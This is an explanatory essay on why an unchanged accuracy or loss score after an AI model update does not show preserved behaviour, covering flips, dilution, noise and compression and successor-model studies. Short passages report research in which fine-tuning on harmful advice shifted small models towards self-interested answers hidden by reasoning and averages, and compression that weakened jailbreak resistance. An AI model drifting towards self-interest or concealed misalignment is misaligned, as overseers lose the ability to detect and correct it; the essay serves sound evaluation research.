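# Do unchanged metrics after a model update show that its behaviour is preserved?

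## What an unchanged score establishes

A deployed AI model consists of numerical parameters, the code that runs them, and the instructions and settings under which that code runs. When developers change any of these, they must decide whether the new version can replace the old one. They usually give both versions the same fixed set of questions and compare one number, the headline metric. This is most often accuracy (the share of questions answered correctly) or loss (a penalty that grows as the model assigns less probability to the right answers). If the number has not changed, they often treat the two versions as equivalent.

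Whether that follows depends on what "equivalent" means, and on how much change can take place underneath a level average.

### Kinds of update

An update is any change to a deployed AI system. In retraining, developers train the model again, on newer data or just from a different random starting point. Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a narrower set of examples, such as medical or legal text. Compression stores the model's parameters at lower numerical precision, or removes some of them, so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Engineers also rewrite the code that trains or serves a model. In the smallest updates, an operator changes only the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every user's message) or a default setting, such as how long the model reasons before it answers.

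Users may not know when a model has changed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, notes that providers update models under unchanged names, and that a change in parameters can alter behaviour anywhere, not only on the task it was meant for. Changing a setting can also alter behaviour. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that reasons before answering, on medical advice, and varied the share of subtly harmful advice in the training set. With reasoning on, the model's answers looked no different from those of a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful share exceeded three-quarters. With reasoning off, the same models' answers shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. Turning off reasoning to save money therefore counts as an update, even though the parameters stay the same.

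### From the same average to the same function

"The same behaviour" can mean at least four things. The weakest is the same average score.

A stronger requirement is that the two versions agree on every item. In the looser sense, this means that each question keeps its grade, and a question whose grade changes in either direction is called a flip. In the stricter sense, the answers themselves must match, and the share of inputs on which they differ is called churn. If the new version replaces one wrong answer with another, that adds to churn but is not a flip.

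Preserving the output distribution is an even stronger requirement. A language model assigns probabilities to all possible responses and draws one. If the old version answers a question correctly nine times in ten and the new one six times in ten, both will probably be right when each is asked only once, even though their distributions differ.

In the strongest sense, preserved behaviour means that the updated model computes the same function as the old one on every input, including inputs nobody has tried. In *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022) define this strict equivalence of two networks f and f′ as f(x) = f′(x) for every x in the input domain. They regard it as often too strong a requirement and also define looser relations. One requires only that two classifiers pick the same top answer on every input. Another requires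 that they rank the possible answers in the same order, as the outputs (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.25, 0.6, 0.15) do despite their different probabilities. A third requires only that the outputs lie within some tolerance ε of each other. Under this third relation, small differences can add up over successive updates. Ten updates can each stay within one point of the previous version while the last is nearly ten points from the original.

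Programmers who rewrite ordinary software aim to preserve its behaviour in the strongest sense, which engineers call preserving semantics. Such a rewrite is usually called refactoring, which Fowler (2004), in *Definition Of Refactoring*, describes as a change to the internal structure of software "without changing its observable behavior". *How Much Can a Behavior-Preserving Changeset Be Decomposed into Refactoring Operations?* (2025) defines functional equivalence as identical outputs for any given input, however much the internal logic differs. *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models* (2026) also includes in observable behaviour the errors a program raises, the state it leaves visible to other programs, and its timing, along with its return values.

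Even for short programs, passing a test suite does not show that behaviour is preserved. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, had six language models rewrite Python code to make it simpler or faster. They then ran each original and its rewrite on 1,000 or 2,000 automatically generated inputs and counted a single mismatch as a failure. Depending on the model, 19 to 35 per cent of the rewrites behaved differently from the original. Of these 933 faulty rewrites, 202 had passed every test that came with the code. The six models are old, and newer ones may well break less. But the share of faulty rewrites that pass depends on the tests as much as the models, and having more tests did not obviously help. In the dataset with about 21 tests per problem, the tests missed as large a share of the faulty rewrites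 as in the dataset with three.

Proving that two neural networks behave the same on every input is mostly infeasible. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) proves that finding an input on which two networks give different top answers is NP-complete, so no known algorithm can do it in polynomial time. The solver-based method of Eleftheriadis and colleagues did not scale even to networks commonly used to recognise handwritten digits.

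An unchanged model can also fail a strict comparison with itself. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines reports asking one model the same question 1,000 times at temperature 0, the setting at which the model always picks the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers agreed for the first 102 tokens, then 992 placed the physicist Richard Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". The answers differed because of rounding. A server handles requests in batches, the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and a different order rounds differently. With code that fixes the order, all 1,000 texts were identical, though the model ran more slowly. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) examined the same effect on token probabilities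 across several types of hardware and found it negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Any comparison of answers or distributions therefore needs a baseline that shows how far the old version differs from itself.

### Cancellation

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and both versions answer 800 of them correctly. Accuracy is 80 per cent before and after. The results, question by question, might be these:

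| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Sixty questions went from right to wrong and sixty from wrong to right, so 12 per cent of the results changed. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) write R for the number of recoveries (wrong to right) and G for the number of regressions (right to wrong). The change in accuracy then depends on R − G, while the number of flips is R + G. If the score is unchanged, R − G is zero, but R + G can still be large.

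An unchanged score limits how many results can have flipped between right and wrong. Each newly wrong answer must be offset by a newly right one, which can only come from a question the old version got wrong. If the old version got 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, at most 400 results can flip, or 40 per cent. In general, the maximum is twice the smaller of the two shares, right and wrong. Every result could therefore flip at 50 per cent accuracy, but no more than 4 per cent could at 98 per cent, so an unchanged score keeps flips within narrow limits when accuracy is nearly perfect.

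The regressions matter most to anyone who has built something on the old version. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls them negative flips and defines the negative flip rate as their number divided by the number of test items, which is 60/1,000, or 6 per cent, in the example. *MUSCLE* (2024) found that, across a range of language-model updates, smaller performance gains came with more negative flips, so a level score is not a sign of few regressions. This is partly arithmetic, because for a given number of flips, a smaller net gain means that more of them are negative.

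Mitra and Mahmud found that gains and losses on individual items can almost cancel out. They rewrote the prompt and left the models unchanged. On a 49-item test of the American hearsay rule, one model gained eight correct answers and lost nine, and another gained seven and lost six. Accuracy changed by only one item for each model, although 35 and 27 per cent of the results changed. Some of those changes may be due to chance, because they graded only one answer per question for each prompt. Gains can also hide losses when the score rises. Xu and Wu (2026) point out in *What Aggregate Scores Miss* that a two-point gain can consist of 100 items that got better and 80 that got worse.

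### Dilution

An average can also stay nearly level when all the damage falls on a small part of the test. If 50 of the 1,000 questions are in Welsh and accuracy on them falls from 80 to 60 per cent, the model gets ten more answers wrong, and the total drops only from 80 to 79 per cent. A subgroup changes the total by its share of the questions times its own change in accuracy, here 0.05 × 20 = 1 point. If accuracy on the other 950 questions rises by about one point, the total stays at about 80 per cent.

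In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro (2019) found performance differences of up to 20 per cent on clinically important subsets of cases, which did not show up in the usual aggregate measures. They did not compare versions of a model, but their finding is relevant to updates because nobody had labelled many of the subsets, and a developer cannot report results for a subgroup without knowing that it exists.

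An unchanged overall score can hide changes in conduct as well as in skill. In a preliminary run, Kaplan scored fine-tuned models on seven dimensions of alignment, meaning tendencies such as accepting human oversight or refusing harmful requests. Particular dimensions shifted, but the overall score did not. Kaplan then wrote new questions for the two clearest shifts, since selecting them after seeing the results risked false alarms, and the shift towards self-interested answers appeared again. The models were small and the harm was deliberate, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about commercial updates. But averages can hide changes without these conditions. Xu and Wu report that OpenAI admitted its team had looked at average and median usage before launching GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, and had missed cases in the long tail where usage was much higher.

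Performance on a large subgroup can also decline without lowering the total score, if other subgroups improve enough to offset it. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1, two versions of an open model from Meta, on 2,000 questions drawn equally from physics, law, psychology and economics. The total score rose by 1.6 points, but in physics, performance declined on more questions than it improved on.

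Dilution is total when no question tests a trait, because no change in that trait, however large, can then affect the score.

Like accuracy, average loss can stay the same while a model's behaviour changes. Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each correct token. Suppose the old version gave two correct tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and the new version gives them 0.8 and 0.3125. The average loss is exactly the same because the product of the two probabilities is still 0.25, but the new version may now give a wrong token a higher probability than the second correct one. As with accuracy, averaging also hides large changes on a few tokens. If p falls from 0.90 to 0.33 on only one token in a hundred, the average loss rises by just 0.01. Loss also depends only on the probability of the correct token, so the remaining probability can move from a harmless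 error to a dangerous one without changing the loss. Perplexity, another common headline metric, is the exponential of average loss and has the same limitations.

### Sampling noise and "no significant difference"

Scores also have sampling error, because a test's questions are a sample of those its developers might have asked, and a different sample would have given a different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy p on n independent questions as √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 80 per cent on 1,000 questions, this is about 1.3 points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 2.5 points either side of the score. The error is much larger on small tests. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calculates a standard error of 4 points for a model scoring 50 per cent on HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 programming tasks.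 Related questions, such as several about one passage, provide less information than the same number of independent questions, and Miller found one test on which accounting for this tripled the standard error.

Comparisons are more precise when both versions answer the same questions and the analyst uses the difference on each question. In the 1,000-question example, comparing two separate averages would give the change in accuracy a standard error of 1.8 points. Using the paired differences, with 120 answers flipping between right and wrong, reduces it to √(0.12/1,000), or 1.1 points. Even then, a measured change of exactly zero is compatible with a true fall of about two points.

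Random sampling of a model's answers also adds noise. *evalci* (2026) notes that two tests of the same unchanged model can differ in score by more than the published gap between two rival models. A flip in a single answer is therefore unreliable evidence that the model's behaviour has changed. Cacioli asked every question ten times per version to find reliable changes, meaning those larger than repeated sampling of one model would produce, and compared the results with the usual single answer at temperature 0. The single answers showed no flip on 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed. They flipped on 329 questions, 83 of which had not reliably changed.

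Developers often deal with noise by running a significance test and reporting "no significant difference", which is weaker evidence that the versions are equal than it sounds. A significance test starts from the assumption that they are equal and rejects it only if the data would be surprising under that assumption. A small test can miss even a large change, so a developer who wanted to find no significant difference could do so by using fewer questions. Suppose the old version gets 40 of 50 questions right and the new one 33. Accuracy has fallen by 14 points, but a standard comparison of the two averages finds no significant difference at the 5 per cent level. With 1,000 questions, the same gap would be clearly significant. In Miller's example with 198 questions and plausible values for the noise, the smallest gap that would be detected four times in five is about 13 points with one answer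 per question and 7.5 points with ten. Detecting a gap of 3 points takes nearly 1,000 questions, even with no noise in the answers themselves.

To support a claim of sameness, the tester must first set a margin, the largest difference that will still count as unimportant. An equivalence test then assumes that the difference is at least as large as the margin unless the data show otherwise. With little data, the test may be unlikely to pass. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, estimate that one comparison of two training methods, with two runs of each, had only about a three per cent chance of passing. Without a full test, Kaplan's rule is a good minimum. It requires anyone who reports "no change" to state how large a change could have gone undetected.

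### What the score does show

An unchanged score on a large enough test is evidence against a general decline. In the 1,000-question example, it makes a fall of much more than two points unlikely for questions of the same kind and mix, under the same prompt, settings and grading. Corrupted parameters, a garbled prompt format or compression heavy enough to make the model worse at everything would normally lower the average, so a quick check of the headline metric can catch them.

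An unchanged score does not show that a model's behaviour is preserved, although a change well beyond the noise does show that something is different. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction for rewritten programs, where a discrepancy refutes equivalence but a passed test is evidence only of the tested behaviour. An unchanged average is weaker evidence than a passed test suite, because every test in a suite has to pass, whereas in an average a new success can offset a new failure. These offsetting changes can be found by counting the questions on which the two models' grades differ, which requires no new model runs because every answer was already graded to compute the averages.

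## Compressed language models: the same accuracy with different answers

Developers usually compress a language model by quantization or pruning. Quantization rounds each parameter so that it fits in fewer bits, typically eight or four instead of sixteen. Pruning sets some parameters to zero or removes whole layers. The developer wants a copy of the model that is less expensive to run, not a better model, so preserving behaviour is more clearly the goal than in most other updates.

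### Flips under a level score

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "flips" in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. They quantized five chat models (three sizes of Llama 2 and two of Yi) with six schemes, three at 8 bits and three at 4. They compared the compressed models with the 16-bit originals on seven tests, including MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Accuracy mostly changed by 0 to 2 per cent, while up to 13.6 per cent of results flipped.

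The 13.6 per cent figure comes from the smallest Llama 2 model, which also lost 2.4 points of accuracy, so other results show more clearly that answers can change while the score stays the same. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, a 4-bit version of the same model matched the original's accuracy exactly, yet 6.1 per cent of its results had flipped. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems for which the model writes out its working, an 8-bit version of Cohere's Command R+ scored 69.522 per cent, the same as the original to three decimal places, but 12.4 per cent of its results had flipped.

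One 8-bit scheme, GPTQ, flipped only 0.3 to 1.4 per cent of answers on MMLU. It rounds the parameters but leaves the values that the model computes along the way at 16 bits. The other two 8-bit schemes round both, and they flipped 2.5 to 13.6 per cent. The number of bits alone is therefore a poor guide to how closely a copy follows its original. Flips were generally less common in larger models and more common on harder tests. Pruning had a similar effect. As Dutta and colleagues removed more of the last layers of Llama 2 13B, flips on MMLU rose steadily from the start, though accuracy hardly changed at first.

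Churn, which also counts changes from one wrong answer to another, was 43 per cent higher than flips on MMLU.

### Why gains nearly match losses

It is not obvious why rounding errors would correct almost as many wrong answers as they spoil right ones. Llama 2 70B got 63 per cent of MMLU questions right, and each question has four options. If compression changed right and wrong answers equally often and picked the new answer at random, every changed right answer would become wrong, but only about one in three changed wrong answers would become right. Losses would outnumber gains by about five to one.

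Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the gap between the probabilities of the model's first and second choices, which they call the top margin. Compression shifts all the probabilities slightly. The answer changes only if the shift lifts another option above the first, so answers with a narrow gap change most easily. Models tend to have narrower gaps on questions they get wrong. For Llama 2 70B on MMLU, the average gap was 0.76 when the answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. In one 4-bit version, 5.0 per cent of right answers changed, compared with 13.2 per cent of wrong ones.

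In their published figures, the original model got 632 of every 1,000 questions right. After compression, about 32 of those answers became wrong. About 49 of the wrong answers also changed, and 24 of those became right. That is half, more than the third expected by chance, presumably because the right answer was often the option the model had ranked second. Accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, although 56 answers had switched between right and wrong.

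This balance is not guaranteed, and it fails when the errors become large enough to overcome wide gaps too. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) tested models on 67 tasks that required using software tools in Polish. When a model with 7 billion parameters went from 8 bits to 3, it lost seven tasks it had passed and gained eight it had failed. At 2 bits, it lost 21 and gained one. The score is therefore most likely to stay about the same when compression is mild or moderate, which is also when developers are most likely to claim that nothing has changed.

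### Measuring the distance from the original

Accuracy and perplexity are capability metrics, which describe how well one model does a task. Dutta and colleagues argue that a copy also needs a distance metric, which describes how far its outputs differ from the original's. Flips are one such metric. Another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models assign to the next token:

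D(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) · ln [P(v) / Q(v)]

Here P(v) and Q(v) are the probabilities that the original and compressed models give to token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Dutta and colleagues average it over every token of every answer option in a test.

On a single question, the size of the KL divergence doesn't always show whether the answer flips. Suppose the original model gives two options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the new version gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.23 but the answer stays the same. If the probabilities instead go from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the divergence is below 0.001 but the answer changes. These differences largely average out over a whole test. On MMLU, ranking the compressed models by KL divergence or by flips gave almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.981.

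Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, studied 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 open models. The number of times the most probable next token changed, whether or not the change affected a grade, grew roughly as the square root of the KL divergence. A small error of size ε moves the gap between the top two tokens by an amount proportional to ε. KL divergence grows with ε², because it is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so the movement in the gap is proportional to the square root of the divergence. A compression method that halves the divergence therefore prevents only about 30 per cent of the changed tokens.

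The conversion also varied fourfold between models and texts, so KL figures from different reports are hard to compare. Felicio recommends comparing total variation instead, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It was nearly equal to the share of changed tokens, with a median ratio of 1.05. In comparisons across different models and texts, using KL divergence to judge which copy was closer gave the wrong answer in 11 per cent of pairs, compared with 1 per cent for total variation.

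Perplexity can also stay the same, because changes on different tokens cancel as they do in average loss. Dutta and colleagues plotted the change in the log-probability of each token in a text under four quantization schemes and found the changes roughly symmetric around zero. They then added random noise with a mean of zero to the log-probabilities of Llama 2 13B. Perplexity stayed at 5.70 however much noise they added. With the most noise, the share of tokens that the model would have predicted correctly fell from 61 to 22 per cent.

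This experiment probably overstates the weakness of perplexity. Noisy probabilities must be rescaled to add up to one, which raises the average loss. If the noise is independent from token to token, the expected rise equals the KL divergence. Even the mildest noise, with a divergence of 0.20, should then have raised perplexity from 5.70 to about 7. Perplexity stayed constant, which suggests that Dutta and colleagues did not rescale. They also offer the noise only as an analogy for compression. Real compression errors can still cancel on a particular text, as their plots indicate, but less completely than in this experiment.

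### Whether flips matter

Dutta and colleagues concede that accuracy may be enough if the model's use closely resembles the benchmark, and that flips are only a warning that may not show up as worse performance. They still take the warning seriously because people mostly use language models to write text, and a multiple-choice score may be a poor guide to how well a model does that. So they also ran MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part writing and reasoning tasks, with GPT-4 grading the answers out of ten. The original Llama 2 70B scored 7.43, and its compressed versions scored between 6.80 and 7.23. When they read the answers, they found that a 4-bit version often failed to follow instructions. For example, when asked to list only books published after 1980, it included some from 1954.

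The MT-Bench scores are weak evidence that flips cause the harm. The 8-bit GPTQ version of Llama 2 70B flipped only 0.26 per cent of MMLU results but scored 0.2 points below the original on MT-Bench. One 8-bit version of Llama 2 13B flipped 8.7 per cent and scored 0.35 points above its original. Dutta and colleagues attribute such gains in the smaller models to noise in GPT-4's grading, but the same noise could account for some of the losses in the larger ones.

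In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) first measured the noise by having the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B answer each of 220 prompts twice. Another language model rated every answer on a seven-point scale. A 4-bit version passed an equivalence test with a margin of 0.3 points, which Kaplan had set in advance. A 3-bit version failed the test, losing 0.5 points on English prose, 0.9 on Chinese and 1.1 on multi-step mathematics.

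In the same experiment, the unmodified model attempted 40 hard mathematics and programming problems twice, and the outcome differed on nine of them. More than a fifth of the results therefore flipped without any compression, which gives a baseline for flips in sampled text. Sampling does not explain the flips on multiple-choice tests, because Dutta and colleagues compared the probabilities of the options directly.

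Flips also do not show whether a model has become worse. Felicio pruned Gemma 3 4B by two methods that gave the same KL divergence and changed nearly the same share of tokens, but one version lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8. KL divergence and accuracy are more closely linked when compression is mild. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) found that, under mild compression, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to KL divergence across seven models. It treats a compressed model as lossless, for practical purposes, if its scores stay within the original's run-to-run range.

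*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) disputes the conclusion that accuracy is unsuitable for finding damage. Its test compares grades on individual questions to check whether a model has lost more correct answers than it has gained, by a wider margin than chance would explain. A version of Llama 3.1 8B clearly had, although its accuracy had dropped by only 0.79 per cent (p ≈ 0.00002). The dispute is partly about what the test is for. A developer who wants to know only whether the model has become worse can ignore losses and gains that balance out, but they matter to a company that has already checked the old model's answers and relies on them.

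### Where the losses fall

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) studied which cases image classifiers get wrong after pruning, which removes some of a model's parameters. They trained 30 models at each level of pruning to separate its effect from ordinary differences between training runs. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, removing half the parameters lowered accuracy from 76.7 to 75.9 per cent, but in 170 classes accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the average. With 70 per cent removed, overall accuracy was still 75.0 per cent, but the number of such classes rose to 372. The classes that did worse lost more accuracy, on average, than the classes that did better gained.

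Some of those classes are false alarms, because at the 5 per cent significance level used, about 50 classes in 1,000 would qualify by chance. Storing the parameters at 16 bits instead of 32 produced 58, close to that number, while 8-bit quantization produced 119 or 144, depending on the method.

The images whose usual label changed were difficult to classify. At 90 per cent pruning they made up a tenth of the ImageNet test set, and the unpruned models got only 40 per cent of them right, compared with 77 per cent overall. In a sample that 85 people examined, the official label was wrong or inadequate for 20 per cent of these images and 9 per cent of the others. This fits the narrow-gap explanation, since compression mostly changes answers that the model gave with low confidence. Some of those changes are harmless because the correct label was itself in doubt, but they also tend to include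 unusual cases.

In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) examined how compression affects different groups of people. They trained a classifier to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond women made up 14 per cent of the training images and blond men 0.85 per cent. Removing 95 per cent of the parameters lowered accuracy from 94.7 to 93.4 per cent. The rate at which the classifier wrongly labelled men as blond rose by about half, from 0.9 to 1.4 per cent, and for older men it doubled. For women it rose only from 4.1 to 4.4 per cent.

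By contrast, the classifier's failures to recognise blond hair rose by 40 per cent among women and by 8 per cent among men, whose failure rate was already above 60 per cent. The total error rate rose by about a quarter for each sex. The extra harm to the rarer group therefore appears in false positives and among older men, but not in the total for men. A subgroup check that reported only total errors would have missed it.

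### Compression studies since 2025

Compression now changes models less than it did in the early studies. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) gathered 1,707 published single-task comparisons of compressed models with their originals. The median share of flips was 13.7 per cent among models that volunteers had quantized from 2023 originals, and 4.8 per cent among one vendor's later compressed versions of Llama 3.1. The typical change in accuracy shrank by the same factor, so the share of flips was still about five times as large. Accuracy was exactly the same in 145 comparisons, but 128 of these still contained flips. Many of the tests were small, which makes exact ties more likely.

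Some compression formats may be close to harmless. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Kurtic and colleagues which found that an 8-bit floating-point format was effectively lossless for Llama 3.1. The 2026 paper's own experiments, which report large changes in behaviour, are less reliable. A small Llama model's score on a science test dropped from 74 to 63 per cent at 8 bits, then stayed at about 62 per cent down to 4 bits, while another model gained ten points at 8 bits. Rounding alone is unlikely to produce that pattern, which suggests that something else differed between the tests of the original and compressed models.

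A model's answers can come to depend on different things even when its accuracy holds steady and few answers flip. In *BEFORE THE FLIP*, Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) used 4-bit quantization to compress a model that answers questions about pictures. Accuracy barely changed, and only 265 of 9,000 answers flipped. But the scores behind the yes-or-no answers could still move towards those the model gives when it receives averaged image data instead of the actual picture.

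*UNICOMP*, by von Rad, Cao and Geiger, is the broadest recent comparison, testing seven compression techniques on more than 40 datasets. Its results for Llama 3.1 8B include scores on Global-MMLU-Lite, which covers 14 languages, and on GSM8K and MATH-500, which test mathematics. They also include a safety score that combines how well the model resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round its safeguards), refuses harmful requests and avoids needless refusals.

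| Version | MMLU (%) | Global-MMLU-Lite (%) | GSM8K (%) | MATH-500 (%) | Safety (original = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.4 | 56.0 | 76.8 | 30.2 | 100 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 61.2 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 22.0 | 98 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 61.4 | 49.3 | 71.6 | 19.8 | 84 |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 58.8 | 51.5 | 73.1 | 24.0 | 102 |
| Wanda, half the parameters pruned | 40.6 | 40.7 | 19.5 | 7.6 | 101 |

GPTQ barely changed the model's MMLU score but cut its MATH-500 score by a third and its score across languages by about an eighth, so a developer who checked only MMLU would miss both losses. Small errors may add up over a long chain of reasoning, whereas they have only one chance to affect the answer to a multiple-choice question. The damage also depends on the model, since Qwen2.5-7B kept 99 per cent of its reasoning score with the same method. Von Rad and colleagues did not find that languages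 with little training data consistently lost more than others.

Heavy pruning is easier to notice because it also lowers the headline metric. *ACE-Compression* (2026) reports that three 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-32B stayed within about one point of the original's 88 per cent on a Chinese exam benchmark, while a pruned version fell to 63 per cent. But milder compression can do more harm on a given task. In the Polish tool-use study, an 11-billion-parameter model lost 19 tasks and gained one when compressed from 8 bits to 4, but lost only 12 and gained six at 3 bits.

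Safety followed capability even less closely than reasoning did. Across 17 combinations of model and method, von Rad and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.04 between retained performance and retained safety. The correlations for fairness and privacy were about 0.35 and not statistically significant. With only 17 combinations, these figures do not show that safety and performance are independent, but individual cases show that one cannot be used as a measure of the other. GPTQ reduced the safety scores of both models while leaving their MMLU scores within about a point of the originals. Pruning with Wanda ruined Llama 3.1 8B's performance in mathematics but left its safety score intact.

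Compressed models may keep their exam knowledge so well partly because developers have long used it to judge compression methods. Many methods use a sample of text to decide which parameters matter most. When von Rad and colleagues used reasoning problems as the sample instead of the usual web text, a pruned Llama 3.1 8B scored 55 per cent on GSM8K instead of 37 and kept its knowledge scores. The same change brought no significant improvement in quantized models. Still, a stable score is weaker evidence that a model's behaviour is preserved in general if developers chose the method because it keeps that score stable.

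Published claims of equivalence rarely come with the evidence to support them. Singh examined 16 such claims in research papers, model descriptions and vendors' documents. None came with a margin stated in advance or with results for individual questions on the tasks in the claim. At the rate of flips typical of MMLU, even if accuracy has not changed at all, a developer needs about 2,200 questions for a good chance of showing that it has stayed within two points, and about 8,700 for one point.

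## Moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol: gains and losses item by item

Unlike a compressed model, which should match its original, a successor should be better than the model it replaces, so its developer wants some answers to change. Customers who rely on the old answers often have to update anyway, because they lose access to the old model when the vendor retires it.

### Negative flips and attempts to prevent them

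*Positive-Congruent Training* studied negative flips in image classifiers. It compared two networks of the same design, trained on the same photographs from different random starting points. Both reached 78.3 per cent accuracy, but they differed on 10.4 per cent of the test images. When the much more accurate ResNet-152 replaced AlexNet, 3 per cent of the images still went from right to wrong.

The proposed remedy penalises the new model during training when its output differs from the old model's, and weights the penalty more heavily on images the old model got right. In a test with two training runs of the same network, this cut negative flips from 6.4 to 2.4 per cent, while the error rate rose only from 30.3 to 30.5 per cent.

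*MUSCLE* applied the idea to language models. It fine-tuned Llama 1 and Llama 2 for HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. Accuracy was almost the same, at 72.7 and 72.9 per cent, but on 10.3 per cent of the items Llama 2 was wrong where Llama 1 had been right. *MUSCLE* then trained a small add-on for the new model. Where the model with the add-on predicted a wrong token, training moved its probabilities towards the old model's. Elsewhere, training kept it close to the new version. Negative flips fell by about 40 per cent, to 6.1 per cent of items.

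Part of that improvement came from higher accuracy, which rose to 79.5 per cent, since a model that makes fewer errors has fewer chances to introduce new ones. *Positive-Congruent Training* corrects for this by dividing the negative flip rate by the rate expected if the two models made their errors independently:

relative rate = negative flip rate / [(1 − old error rate) × new error rate]

By this measure, the add-on reduced negative flips from 52 to 41 per cent of the expected number, a drop of about a fifth. The method for image classifiers reduced them from 30 to 11 per cent.

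Both remedies require access to the model's parameters, which customers who use a model over the internet do not have, so they can only measure what has changed. Mitra and Mahmud cite a 2024 study in which Ma and colleagues used hosted models to detect toxic text. Even when an update raised average accuracy, some previously correct predictions became wrong in 87.9 per cent of cases.

### When a change counts as reliable

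Xu and Wu studied GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, three successive flagship models from OpenAI. They used 500 graduate-level questions from SuperGPQA, 100 olympiad problems from Omni-MATH hard, and 300 prompts from IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. Each model answered every item 50 times, giving 135,000 responses in total. They changed no setting except the model name.

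Fifty answers give an estimate of a model's chance of getting an item right. Suppose GPT-5.5 gets an item right 40 times and Sol 25 times. Fisher's exact test calculates how often randomly dividing the 65 right and 35 wrong answers into two groups of 50 would produce a split at least this uneven. Here, that would happen only three or four times in 1,000.

But with 500 questions, a 5 per cent significance level could produce up to about 25 false alarms. Xu and Wu therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the m items from smallest to largest p-value, finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and accepts all items up to that rank. On average, this keeps false alarms to at most about 5 per cent of the accepted items.

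A reliable change also had to be at least 20 percentage points, or ten of the 50 answers. Xu and Wu called an item "practically equivalent" if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference lay entirely within 20 points of zero, and they classed the rest as inconclusive. A practically equivalent item may still have changed. One that falls from 98 to 90 per cent would qualify, although a customer who sends thousands of similar requests might notice the extra failures.

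Lowering the threshold from 20 points to 10 made little difference. On SuperGPQA, the share of items that changed reliably between GPT-5.5 and Sol rose only from 12.0 to 12.4 per cent. Smaller changes seldom pass the significance test with 50 answers per model, so detecting them would take more runs.

Xu and Wu then checked how many reliable changes their method would find if the models did not differ. For each item, they pooled the 100 answers from two models, randomly assigned 50 to each model, and repeated the whole classification. They did this 1,000 times. For every test and pair of models, at least 95 per cent of the reshuffles produced no reliable changes, so sampling noise is very unlikely to explain the changes they found.

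The check does not rule out changes in how OpenAI ran the models. Xu and Wu collected all the answers from GPT-5.4 first, then GPT-5.5, then Sol, over two weeks in July and August 2026. A server change during that time would look like a difference between models. Retesting an earlier model at the end would have helped to separate server changes from model differences.

### Gains and losses beneath the averages

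All three tests contained both reliable gains and reliable losses at each step. The remaining items in each row were inconclusive.

| Update | Test | Change in average (points) | Reliably better (%) | Reliably worse (%) | Practically equivalent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2 | 5.0 | 77.0 |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0 | 6.0 | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3 | 8.3 | 55.7 |
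| GPT-5.5 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6 | 4.4 | 80.4 |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0 | 15.0 | 67.0 |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 57.0 |

The smallest change in average score was a 1.4-point rise on SuperGPQA from GPT-5.5 to Sol. Sol did reliably better on 38 questions and reliably worse on 22. A customer who looked only at the average would see a slight improvement, even if their work resembled the 22 questions on which Sol did worse.

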